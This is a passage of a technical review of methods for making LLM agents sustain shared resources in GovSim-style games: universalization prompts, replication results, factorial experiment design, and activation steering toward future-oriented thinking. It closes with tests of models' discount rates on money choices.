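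Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CoopEval* that, in practice, prompts about long-term thinking work only if the people who run the agents choose to use them. A fishing company that profits from a larger catch has little reason to tell its agent to make sacrifices. *CoopEval* instead changes the game, for example by letting agents sign contracts that pay others to cooperate. Without such changes, all six recent models defected throughout its one-shot dilemmas.

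## Prompts that state what happens if everyone takes the same

A trait prompt describes a kind of decision-maker and leaves the agent to work out how such a person would fish. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues instead gave each agent a sentence stating what happens to the resource if everyone takes more than a certain amount, and groups survived about four months longer on average. But the sentence included the sustainable catch, so the agents may have improved by copying that number rather than by thinking ahead.

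### Universalization as a way of choosing

Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. The idea comes from Kant's moral philosophy, and Piatti and colleagues cite psychological research in which it shaped people's moral judgments about social dilemmas. In the lake scenario, asking this question makes the harm of a small extra catch easier to see. If one fisher takes an extra ton, the stock is two tons lower next month, but if all five do, it is ten tons lower.

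Economists also study universalization as a rule for choosing a strategy. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, applies it to social dilemmas under the name "Kantian behavior". A fisher who follows the rule compares what it would get if all five fishers did the same thing. If they all take 10 tons a month, each has a stream of fish worth $10/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the discount factor. If they all grab as much as they can, each gets 20 tons once. Holding back is at least as good when

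$$\frac{10}{1-d} \ge 20, \quad\text{or}\quad d \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

A sole owner has the same threshold, while a selfish fisher in a group of five needs 5/6. The rule also works with a known last month. In month 11, holding back brings each fisher 10 tons now and 20 next month if everyone does it, and grabbing brings 20 tons now, so the threshold is again 1/2. The weakness of the rule is that such a fisher holds back even when it knows that the other four will strip the lake. (If the fishers had boats of different sizes, "the same" would also need a definition, such as the same tonnage or the same share of each boat's capacity.)

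Universalization replaces a guess about the others with an assumption, but the agent still has to predict how the stock will respond.

### One sentence in each agent's memory

GovSim's harvest prompt includes a list of the agent's memories, and Piatti and colleagues added one more. In the fishery, the added memory was that "if everyone fishes more than F tons", the stock will shrink next month. The program replaces F with the sustainability threshold for the current stock.

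The paper defines F as the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons for a full lake. The agents more likely saw each fisher's share, 10 tons. The printed sentence for the pollution story gives a limit of 10 widgets per factory owner, and in the best fishery runs every agent took exactly 10 tons a month. But 10 is right only when the resource is full. With 60 units left, the limit is 6 each. Anyone who reuses these prompts should check that the number changes with the stock.

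Piatti and colleagues tested the sentence on 14 models, all of them now old, with five runs in each of the three stories. They left two model-story combinations out of the averages because those groups already survived all twelve months. In the other 40, the sentence raised survival by an average of 4 months, the catch by 29 units per agent and efficiency by 24 percentage points. They give no average for over-usage, but the changes in their appendix average a fall of about 20 points.

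The averages hide large differences. The table gives survival times in months, without and with the sentence, for six of the models.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
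| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

Over the same 40 combinations, survival rose by 6.0 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution story. The agents received a limit in all three, but this was not always enough, since Mixtral-8x7B applied it only in the fishery.

Lower over-usage does not always mean that the resource lasts longer. In Llama-3-70B's pasture runs, over-usage fell from 40.5% to 21.2% with the sentence, but every group still emptied the pasture in the first month. Equality also fell, from 92% to 67%, so fewer agents probably took too much, but those that did took more.

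(The row labelled GPT-4 is also unreliable. Its changes match GPT-4-turbo's baseline scores. In the fishery, for example, it shows a gain of 11.2 tons per agent, the difference between 120 with the sentence and GPT-4-turbo's 108.8 without it. GPT-4's own baseline was 32.5. Either the label or the comparison is wrong.)

### Three ingredients

The sentence combines a moral idea, a prediction and a computed limit.

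The words "if everyone" only weakly express the moral idea of universalizing, which means starting from one's own plan and considering what would happen if others copied it. Here the program has already chosen the amount and worked out the result. The sentence also doesn't tell the agent to act on that result.

The sentence predicts that the stock will be smaller next month, which is a short horizon for an intervention meant to encourage long-term thinking. It doesn't mention the collapse of the lake or the loss of later income.

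Stating the limit means the agents don't have to calculate it. Otherwise, each agent would have to recognize that the group can take half of the stock, divide that half by five, and repeat the calculation whenever the stock changes. Stating the limit also helps the agents coordinate, because all five receive the same number before they first fish.

Piatti and colleagues' tests outside the game suggest that this calculation was an obstacle. In one test, models had to work out the sustainability threshold assuming everyone harvests equally, and their scores accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time between models. In another, models had to choose a catch without any discussion, and even the best models chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time.

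GPT-4o's results in the fishery also suggest that the number mattered. Its groups already lasted all twelve months without the sentence, but each agent caught only 71.4 tons, or about 6 a month. With the sentence, each caught 117.2 tons, or almost 10 a month. A warning about overfishing should not lead a cautious agent to catch more, unless it prompts the agent to recalculate the limit. The increase is easy to explain if the agents responded to the sentence's implication that 10 tons is safe.

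### Three replications

Curvo and colleagues repeated the comparison in the fishery with eight of the original models and four others. The table gives their averages, with catches in tons per agent.

| Model | Survival without the sentence | Survival with it | Catch without the sentence | Catch with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
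| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 24.7 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 120.0 | 120.0 |

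The survival times are the safer comparison, since several of the catches without the sentence are higher than the rules of the game allow.

GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 saved the lake with or without the sentence. Both Llama-2 models lost it in the first month either way, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted only one month longer with the sentence. The other six models gained between 5.7 and 11 months. Curvo and colleagues summarise this as large models not needing the sentence and smaller ones failing without it, but Llama-3-70B, which is not a small model, also needed it. (Their discussion of the two Qwen models contradicts their own tables. It describes Qwen2.5-7B as doing worse with the sentence, when its survival rose from 1.0 month to 7.7.)

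The effect of the number is clearest in GPT-4o-mini. Without the sentence, every agent took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake. With it, every agent in every run took 10 tons a month for the whole year. If each agent had worked out a more cautious catch for itself, the amounts would probably have differed a little.

The replication used few runs, so its results can change a lot by chance. Curvo and colleagues planned three runs for each of the original models and five for their new experiments, although Qwen2.5-7B's survival rate of 0.3 fits three runs better than five. All of their Llama-3-8B runs with the sentence lasted twelve months, compared with one in five of Piatti and colleagues'. Piatti and colleagues' appendix covers universalization in all three stories, not only in the fishery as Curvo and colleagues write. The sentence helped most in the fishery.

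In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) varied how abstractly the prompt expressed universalization. They also tried a prompt based on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer models, including Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, coped better when the limits were only implicit. In the same environment, models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size but needed more computation.

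This pattern makes sense if an explicit number replaces a calculation that newer models can do themselves. Alternatively, newer models may have seen the lake and its 10-ton solution during training, because GovSim's code and prompts have been public since 2024. Testing models on a lake with a different capacity and growth rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

The most direct evidence comes from *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026), which used recent small models with downloadable weights, again including Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sustained the resource, which only much larger models had done in 2024. The universalization prompt improved the results, but Silverio et al. traced most of the improvement to the numerical instructions rather than to the principle. They then added prompts based on other kinds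 of social reasoning, and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

Their finding fits the increase in GPT-4o's catches and the uniform behaviour of GPT-4o-mini. But when the number is already enough to solve the problem, a principle can seem to add little, even if it would have helped without the number.

### Testing the principle and the number separately

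A two-by-two test can detect this. The experimenter runs the same model in the same game with four different additions to the agents' memory:

| | No number | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **No principle** | The lake was calm this morning. | The sustainable catch this month is 10 tons per fisher. |
| **Principle** | Before deciding, ask what would happen to the lake if everyone caught as much as you plan to. | Both the question and the sustainable catch. |

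The remark about the calm lake controls for the effect of adding a memory. Phrasing the principle as a question means the agent has to make the prediction itself. The program recalculates the sustainable catch every month. GovSim's original sentence can serve as a fifth condition, since its wording differs from the other four.

Suppose the average catch per agent is 20 tons with neither addition, 35 with the principle, 95 with the number and 110 with both. Write these averages as $Y_0$, $Y_P$, $Y_N$ and $Y_{PN}$. The average effect of each ingredient is

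$$\text{principle} = \frac{(Y_P - Y_0) + (Y_{PN} - Y_N)}{2} = \frac{15+15}{2} = 15,$$

$$\text{number} = \frac{(Y_N - Y_0) + (Y_{PN} - Y_P)}{2} = \frac{75+75}{2} = 75.$$

Of the 90 tons that the full prompt adds, 75 come from the number. The effects add up neatly because the principle is worth 15 tons whether or not the agents have the number. The interaction measures any departure from this:

$$(Y_{PN} - Y_N) - (Y_P - Y_0) = 15 - 15 = 0.$$

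Real results are unlikely to be so tidy. The next table shows other possible patterns, again with invented averages in tons per agent.

| Neither | Principle | Number | Both | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 110 | 110 | The agents follow the number, and the principle adds nothing. |
| 20 | 110 | 20 | 110 | The agents can work out the limit once they consider the question, but they ignore a bare number. |
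| 20 | 110 | 110 | 110 | Either ingredient is enough. |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 110 | The agents need both a limit and a reason to respect it. |
| 70 | 70 | 115 | 115 | The agents were too cautious, and the number corrects them. |
| 118 | 118 | 118 | 118 | The baseline leaves no room for improvement. |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | The agents cannot use either ingredient, or do not want to. |

When either the principle or the number is enough on its own, a smaller experiment can mislead. An experimenter who starts with the full prompt and deletes the principle sees 110 tons both times and concludes that the principle is useless, but it adds 90 tons when the agents don't have the number. The interaction is $0 - 90 = -90$.

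Results should include survival times as well as catches. If the prompt raises survival but leaves catches low, it has made the agents too cautious without helping them find how much they can sustainably take.

The interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise from all four conditions. In the fishery, Llama-3-8B's catches with Piatti and colleagues' sentence had a standard deviation of about 25 tons. If every condition varied that much, the interaction's standard error with five runs per condition would be $\sqrt{4 \times 25^2/5}$, or about 22 tons, and the experiment would usually miss an interaction of 30 tons. With 20 runs per condition, the standard error would fall to about 11 tons.

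A false number can show whether the agents check what they read. Suppose the prompt gives the sustainable catch as 12 tons per fisher per month. Agents that copy the number empty the lake in the third month. An agent that checks it will find that five catches of 12 tons leave 40 tons in the lake, which grow back to only 80, and should choose a smaller catch.

### What the agents could not work out alone

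Some models can state this consequence without being given it in the prompt. When Curvo and colleagues put four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent in the same fishery, the GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month. In one conversation they reprint, a DeepSeek-V3 agent warned that the lake would suffer if everyone increased their catches and suggested a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent, which had caught 20 tons, agreed. Groups with this mix lasted twelve months in every run.

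The universalization prompt therefore added little for DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o-mini could use the limit when given it. GPT-4o-mini might have been able to find the limit itself, but groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake before their first conversation, and nobody had asked them to consider what would happen if all five took 20 tons.

A prompt can help by asking a better question, even if it leaves the calculation to the agents. Yuan and colleagues asked agents that could not communicate to work out how the whole team should divide the task, then do their own part. In GovSim, this raised the total gain to 400, compared with 207 for agents that predicted what the others would do and responded to that. In the lake scenario, working out everyone's share is close to universalization, because the fishers are identical and so have equal shares.

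For the weaker models of 2024, the GovSim sentence mainly supplied a limit that they did not calculate reliably. Some made little use of it. Even with the sentence, Llama-2-13B groups emptied the resource in the first month of all three stories. The limit holds only for one stock and one growth rate. If the fish left in a full lake of 100 tons grew by 20% a month instead of doubling, the group could sustainably take only about 17 tons, or 3.3 each. Agents that had learned only to take 10 tons each would reduce the stock to 60 tons in the first month, while agents that had learned to consider what happens if everyone takes the same amount could work out the new limit. An experiment on foresight should therefore prompt agents to consider the consequences without giving them the limit.

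## Steering the model's activations toward the future

Activation steering adds no text to the prompt, so it cannot give the agent a catch limit to copy. In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, the steering vectors come from the same questionnaire statements as the trait prompt.

### Computing and adding the vector

The procedure has six steps:

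1. Wrap long-term and short-term statements from the questionnaire in an instruction to follow the trait when making decisions.
2. Combine the statements with a set of varied text endings, using the same endings for both kinds.
3. Run the model on every text and record the last token's hidden state at each layer from 20 to 60.
4. Match each long-term text with a short-term one, and subtract the pair's mean from both hidden states.
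5. At each layer, compute the first principal component of these deviations, which is the direction along which they vary most.
6. During play, add this vector, multiplied by the steering strength, to the hidden state at each of those layers whenever the model generates a token.

If $e^L_k$ and $e^S_k$ are the hidden states for pair $k$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$\mu_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^L_k + e^S_k\right), \qquad c_\ell = \mathrm{PC}_1\{e^L_k - \mu_k,\; e^S_k - \mu_k\}, \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha c_\ell.$$

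The last token's hidden state reflects the topic and grammar of the text as well as the trait, so varying the endings makes it easier to find what the long-term texts have in common. vgel's *representation engineering* describes a similar recipe that generates the texts with about ten lines of code and fits the vectors in about a minute, using a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the models here.

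Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the calculation works. Suppose that three endings give these states:

| Ending | Long-term text | Short-term text | Pair mean | Deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) and (-2, 0) |
| B | (5, 6) | (1, 4) | (3, 5) | (2, 1) and (-2, -1) |
| C | (4, 9) | (0, 11) | (2, 10) | (2, -1) and (-2, 1) |

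The second number depends mostly on the ending, and subtracting each pair's mean removes most of that variation. In the resulting deviations, the squares of the first numbers sum to 24, the squares of the second numbers sum to 4, and the products of the two numbers sum to zero. The first principal component is therefore $(1, 0)$, the direction that separates long-term from short-term texts.

If the agent's hidden state during play is $(1, 5)$, a strength of 3 moves it to $(4, 5)$, where the long-term texts lie. A strength of 10 moves it to $(11, 5)$, far from any state in the table. Strong steering may produce nonsense because it puts the model in states it never reaches on its own.

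### What an implementer has to settle

Nguyen and colleagues print the pair mean as $\frac{1}{2}(e^L_k - e^S_k)$, but the minus sign should be a plus. In the example, the minus sign turns the deviations for ending C into $(2, 10)$ and $(-2, 12)$, and the first principal component then lies within two degrees of vertical. Steering with that vector would change the topic of the text and barely affect the agent's concern for the future. The published vectors had the intended effect, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

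A principal component also has no fixed sign. Both $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are valid in the example, and the sign that software returns may differ across the 41 layers. Some layers would then push toward the future and others away from it. The fix is to project the original texts onto each vector and reverse any vector on which the long-term texts score lower on average.

The pairing is also unclear. The formula needs a partner from the other set for every text, but if each sample is a pair of questionnaire items, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, the five long-term statements make 10 pairs and the seven short-term statements make 21. They may have meant one long-term statement paired with one short-term statement, which gives 35 combinations. Using all 35, with the same ending on both sides of each pair, is a simple and balanced choice.

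An implementer could also use the average difference between long-term and short-term states instead of the principal component. In the example, this is $(4, 0)$, which points in the same direction. The two methods give different directions when the pairs differ a lot in irrelevant ways. If the second numbers in pairs B and C differed by 6 instead of 2, still in opposite directions, the principal component would be vertical, while the average difference would still be $(4, 0)$. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) reports that the average difference did better on most tasks, and that principal components can perform poorly in such cases.

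Some implementations compute the principal component from the differences, which here are $(4, 0)$, $(4, 2)$ and $(4, -2)$. Standard software first subtracts their average, which leaves $(0, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$ and removes the contrast between long-term and short-term. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad found this problem in vgel's software library when one side of every pair was the same text. Vectors from two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the average difference. Nguyen and colleagues' method avoids the problem because its deviations come in opposite pairs, so they already average zero.

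The next choice is which tokens to steer. Nguyen and colleagues' notation refers to the last token's hidden state, whereas Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add their vectors at every position in the prompt and the answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start at the last token of the prompt and stop after one or five tokens. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect on behaviour while reducing accuracy less on knowledge and mathematics questions. The effect could also last through the model's reasoning and change how it wrote its final answer, so brief steering might work for fishers that reason before naming a catch. But the tasks concerned safety, tone and formatting, and none involved a choice in a game.

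Finally, steering strengths are hard to compare across models, because the same $\alpha$ is a larger push in a model with smaller hidden states. Steering more layers also increases the total push, because each layer builds on the output of the one below. Ong and colleagues rescale their vectors by a factor for each layer to make strengths more comparable. A paper that reports $\alpha$ should also give the length of the vector, the typical length of the hidden states and the number of steered layers.

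### Longer survival without more apples

Nguyen and colleagues searched for usable steering strengths in the two-agent apple game and found a range of -0.6 to 0.4 for Llama-3.1-70B and -5 to just under 5 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Outside these ranges, the agents could produce text unrelated to the game, as Qwen did at a strength of 5. Qwen's wider range does not show that it is harder to steer, because its hidden states may just be larger.

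Within the usable range, stronger steering made both models less greedy, and the apples lasted longer. But for Llama, strengths above 0.1 lengthened survival without raising the reward, because agents stopped collecting apples even when it was safe. Only about a quarter of Llama's positive range was therefore useful for cooperation.

Under the game's rules, this loss can be large. Suppose each agent stays in its own region and picks one apple every ten steps. The apples will almost certainly last all 50 steps, but the two agents together earn only 50, less than half of the roughly 115 that two greedy agents earn. Tuning the steering strength on survival alone would favour agents like these.

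Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between considering future consequences and making strategic decisions. Another reading is that the vector mostly produces restraint. A little restraint helps agents that are too greedy, and more of it hurts, whether or not the agents look further ahead. Under either explanation, the agent may understand regrowth no better at a strength of 0.4 than at zero.

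Researchers could choose the steering strength better by adapting Zhu and Zhu's tuning rule. Zhu and Zhu tried several strengths on a separate set of examples and chose the one that changed behaviour most while keeping at least 80% of the model's ordinary accuracy. In the lake scenario, a researcher could choose the strength that gives the highest total catch in pilot runs, provided the steered agents still predict next month's stock about as well as unsteered ones.

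The pilot should also check that the agents still give valid answers. Chojnacki (2025, *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*) did this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where "green" meant cooperate and "blue" meant defect. For each model, he chose steering strengths at which the probabilities of these two words still added up to nearly one.

However, a steering strength that produces valid moves can still degrade the model's text, so the moves alone are not enough to choose a strength. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) steered Llama-3-8B with a cooperation vector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured cooperation by comparing only the probabilities of the two action words. Cooperation rose from 39% without steering to 82% at a strength of 10 and 97% at 15, but the model's text had visibly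 degraded by 10 and collapsed into repetition at 20.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos avoided this by setting the hidden state's component along the vector to a fixed value, at one layer and only at the last token. This raised the probability of cooperating from 0% to about 93%, and the text stayed fluent throughout. Nguyen and colleagues did not try this method, but it might widen the usable range for a future-oriented vector.

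Steering with negative strengths needs separate tests. Sun and Zhang (2026) computed an altruism vector for Qwen-2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games*. In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of $100 to give another, steering at a strength of 3 raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Negative steering had weaker effects, and strengths below -2 made the model more generous again. Subtracting a future-oriented vector may similarly not produce a properly short-sighted agent.

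### Groups that talk, and a simpler vector

In Nguyen and colleagues' five-agent versions of the fishery, pasture and pollution stories, steered groups also harvested more and lasted longer than self-interested groups.

The steered agents also talked more about sustainability and the long term. They had no trait text to echo, so the vector must have caused this change. It might not have changed their aims, though, because a vector built from sentences about the future may simply make such words more likely. Sun and Zhang found a clear mismatch between words and decisions with a vector for forgiveness. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering made the model's explanations sound more forgiving, but its decisions became less forgiving.

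To test whether the questionnaire was necessary, Nguyen and colleagues computed another vector from just two sentences, one stating that the agent prefers long-term benefits and the other that it prefers short-term benefits. The table compares the two vectors.

| Story | Harvest, questionnaire vector | Harvest, one-pair vector | Rounds survived, questionnaire vector | Rounds survived, one-pair vector |
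|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 289 | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 111 | 9 | 2 |
| Pollution | 302 | 108 | 10 | 2 |

Under GovSim's usual limits, groups steered with the one-pair vector harvested only slightly more than the 100 units that immediate collapse yields. The questionnaire vector raised harvests to between 48% and 61% of the sustainable total of 600 units.

The comparison shows that the source sentences matter, but not why. More sentences may average out the peculiarities of any one wording. The questionnaire also covers willingness to make sacrifices and to take warnings seriously, as well as time. Chojnacki's results make the part about sacrifice a plausible cause. He used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's hidden states into thousands of features, and found a feature in Gemma-2B that responds to mentions of sacrifice. The average defection rate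 was 69% when he steered against this feature and 22% when he steered toward it.

A vector built from many paraphrases of the simple pair would separate the effect of the number of sentences from that of their content. It would need its own search for the best steering strength. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a search for the one-pair vector, so an unsuitable strength could explain part of its poor performance.

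### Choosing between a prompt and a vector

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan et al., 2026) compared prompting with steering on Llama-3.3-70B. In one task, the agent chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a larger prize or nothing. Without intervention, it began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Prompting it to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25 tokens, even though that prize was smaller than the guaranteed 50. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder lowered the threshold from about 125 tokens to about 75 at one setting and to between 65 and 70 at a stronger one.

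Fan and colleagues got their finest control from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell risky from safe choices by the model's hidden states. They used the probe's weights as the steering vector and could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. A researcher could use the same approach to give fishers different degrees of patience and see how patient a group must be before it starts to save the lake. This would require a vector that actually changes patience, and Fan and colleagues tested only single agents.

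Better prompts narrowed the gap on some tasks. When the agent had to accept or reject a share of 100 tokens, worked examples with reasoning gradually shifted the smallest offer it would accept from about 10 to 40 tokens. On a creativity task that asked for uses for a brick, prompting the model to reason step by step raised scores by 1.5 points, while feature steering did not raise them. Studies that claim an advantage for steering should therefore compare it with a well-developed prompt as well as a one-line persona.

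Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), one method that steered all layers beat prompting on a set of personality traits for all three language models, but its advantage was not consistent in other tests. Zhu and Zhu found that prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box. Steering worked better for refusing harmful requests and for giving the answer in plain text, which the models may have been reluctant to do. Steering could likewise work better than prompting if a model has a strong habit of overfishing, but none of these studies tested that.

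The table summarises the practical differences for an experiment on shared resources.

| | Trait prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Any model | Hidden states, so usually a model with downloadable weights |
| Preparation | A few sentences | Paired texts, a vector for each layer and a search for usable strengths |
| Cost during play | Extra text in every call | One small addition per steered layer |
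| Fine control | Uneven, since small changes in wording can have large effects | Continuous, but only part of the range may be useful |
| Likely failures | The agent echoes the text or plays a character | Excessive restraint or unrelated text |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the intervention | The meaning of the vector needs separate tests |

Steering adds little compute once the vector is ready. Most of the compute goes to running a large model locally and repeating the game at many steering strengths. Fan and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds of examples. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data, but it is unnecessary if someone has already published one for the model.

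Steering can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Ong and colleagues steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. The most common pattern, a change in how elaborate or terse the answers were, accounted for about 64% of the variation in effects. A fisher that gives longer answers may reason more before it names a catch, and that alone could change the catch. Recording the length of each answer makes this easy to check.

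Comparing vectors is not enough to predict such effects. The similarity between two vectors, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Effects could even have opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A future-oriented vector that looks unrelated to an altruism vector could therefore still make the agents more generous. (Ong and colleagues did not measure prompts in the same way, so their results do not show that trait prompts have fewer side effects.)

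### Whether a vector works in other games

Nguyen and colleagues computed their vectors from general statements about the future, not from examples of any game. The method then worked in the apple game and in three GovSim stories, which is some evidence that it is not tied to one task. However, the experiments used different versions of Llama, and a vector is specific to the model that produced it. More importantly, all four settings reward agents for taking less, so a vector that only reduced the amount taken would transfer between them just as well.

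Steering vectors for other traits can transfer between games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, built a vector for Llama-3.1-8B from generous and selfish prompts in the Dictator Game. The same vector increased contributions in a public goods game and offers in the Ultimatum Game. In the Trust Game, where a player can invest money with a partner who may return some of it, the vector raised average investment from 16.4% of the player's money to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered investment to 2.8%. Answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed, so the vector was not simply making the model write larger numbers. *MetaSteer* (2026) finds that methods that steer ordinary text more successfully also tend to give more control over agents' choices in games.

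Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had less success with their cooperation vector. It had no reliable effect in a game of pure conflict, and in a coordination game it changed choices only at strengths that damaged the model's text. The vector increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but hunting a hare is safer, it pushed the model toward the hare.

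When they recomputed the vector from three new sets of prompts, the resulting vectors were nearly identical to one another but almost perpendicular to the original, and setting the hidden state's component along a new vector hardly changed the model's choices. Researchers should therefore publish their vectors as well as the method for computing them. Otherwise, a failed replication could mean either that the effect does not transfer or that the new vector points in a different direction.

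The most useful tests of a future-oriented vector are games in which agents who look ahead contribute more, such as Cleanup and the collective-risk game. If steered agents preserve the fish in a fishing game but contribute less in these games, the vector has probably made them passive.

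## Checking what a steering vector has changed

Steered groups in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* made their fish stock last longer. The vector, built from statements about the future, could have made the agents more patient, more generous or more cautious, or it could have changed little except their vocabulary. Each possibility would lead to different behaviour outside the fishing task, so simple choices about money can help to tell them apart.

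### Measuring patience with money

In an intertemporal choice test, a person or a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Repeating the question with different amounts and delays shows how much extra reward makes the wait worthwhile. A discount function summarises the answers as a curve that gives the present value of a reward at each delay.

A constant discount factor $d$ produces an exponential curve. Researchers usually describe people with a hyperbolic one instead:

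$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $A$ is the amount, $D$ is the delay in days and $k$ is the discount rate. A higher $k$ means less patience.

A person is offered 80 dollars now or 100 dollars in 60 days. At $k = 0.013$, a typical human value, the later payment is worth $100/1.78$, or about 56 dollars, so the person takes the 80. At $k = 0.0025$ it is worth $100/1.15$, or about 87 dollars, so the person waits. The two options are equal at $k = (100/80 - 1)/60$, or about 0.0042, so a single choice shows only whether the person's $k$ is above or below that value.

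The two kinds of curve differ when both payments are delayed further. If each arrives a year later, the person with $k = 0.013$ values the 80 dollars at 13.9 and the 100 at 15.3, and so switches to waiting for the 100. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because the extra year shrinks both values by the same factor. A fisher who discounts hyperbolically could therefore plan to hold back next year and still overfish today.

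In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum up to three years later. They varied the implied interest rate from 5% to 200% a year and swapped the order of the options. GPT-4 was less patient than people. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the size of the later reward, so no discount rate could describe them.

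### Models that look patient

More recent models give very different results on a standard questionnaire. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models this questionnaire, a set of 27 money choices that psychologists use to estimate the discount rate $k$. The estimate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with 0.013 for people. They report that the models' rates were 3 to 8 times lower than human ones, but the lower figure comes from Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user. Without that role, the range is 5 to 8 times.

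If models are already this patient, impatience may not explain why they overharvest. Suppose four of the lake's five fishers each take 10 tons every month, and the fifth chooses between twelve monthly catches of 10 tons and a single catch of 60 tons now. With 30-day months and $k = 0.0025$, the twelve catches are worth about 88 tons today, so holding back is clearly better. With the human rate of 0.013, they are worth about 49 tons, so the fisher takes the 60. A model that discounts fish as it discounts money on the questionnaire, and still overharvests, must have another reason, such as poor foresight or distrust of the others.

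However, a second method gave almost the opposite result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the same 27 questions and searched for the later sum at which the model switched to waiting, up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of them, with a median $k$ of 0.018, which is less patient than people. At that rate, the twelve catches are worth about 42 tons, so the fisher should take the 60, whereas the first method found the model patient enough to save the lake.

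Asking Qwen3-4B to explain itself before answering made its answers stranger. They had a switching point on only 10 questions, and the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, with the explanation that it needed immediate access to the money.

Other work also casts doubt on the idea that each model has a stable discount rate. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, modelled the probability of choosing the later payment as

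$$P_{\text{later}} = \sigma(b_0 + b_d D + b_p r),$$

where $D$ is the delay, $r$ is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A longer delay should make waiting less attractive, so $b_d$ should be negative. For Qwen3-4B the fitted surface sloped the wrong way, and longer delays required less compensation. No ordinary discount function can produce that. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, although it discounted little over short delays.

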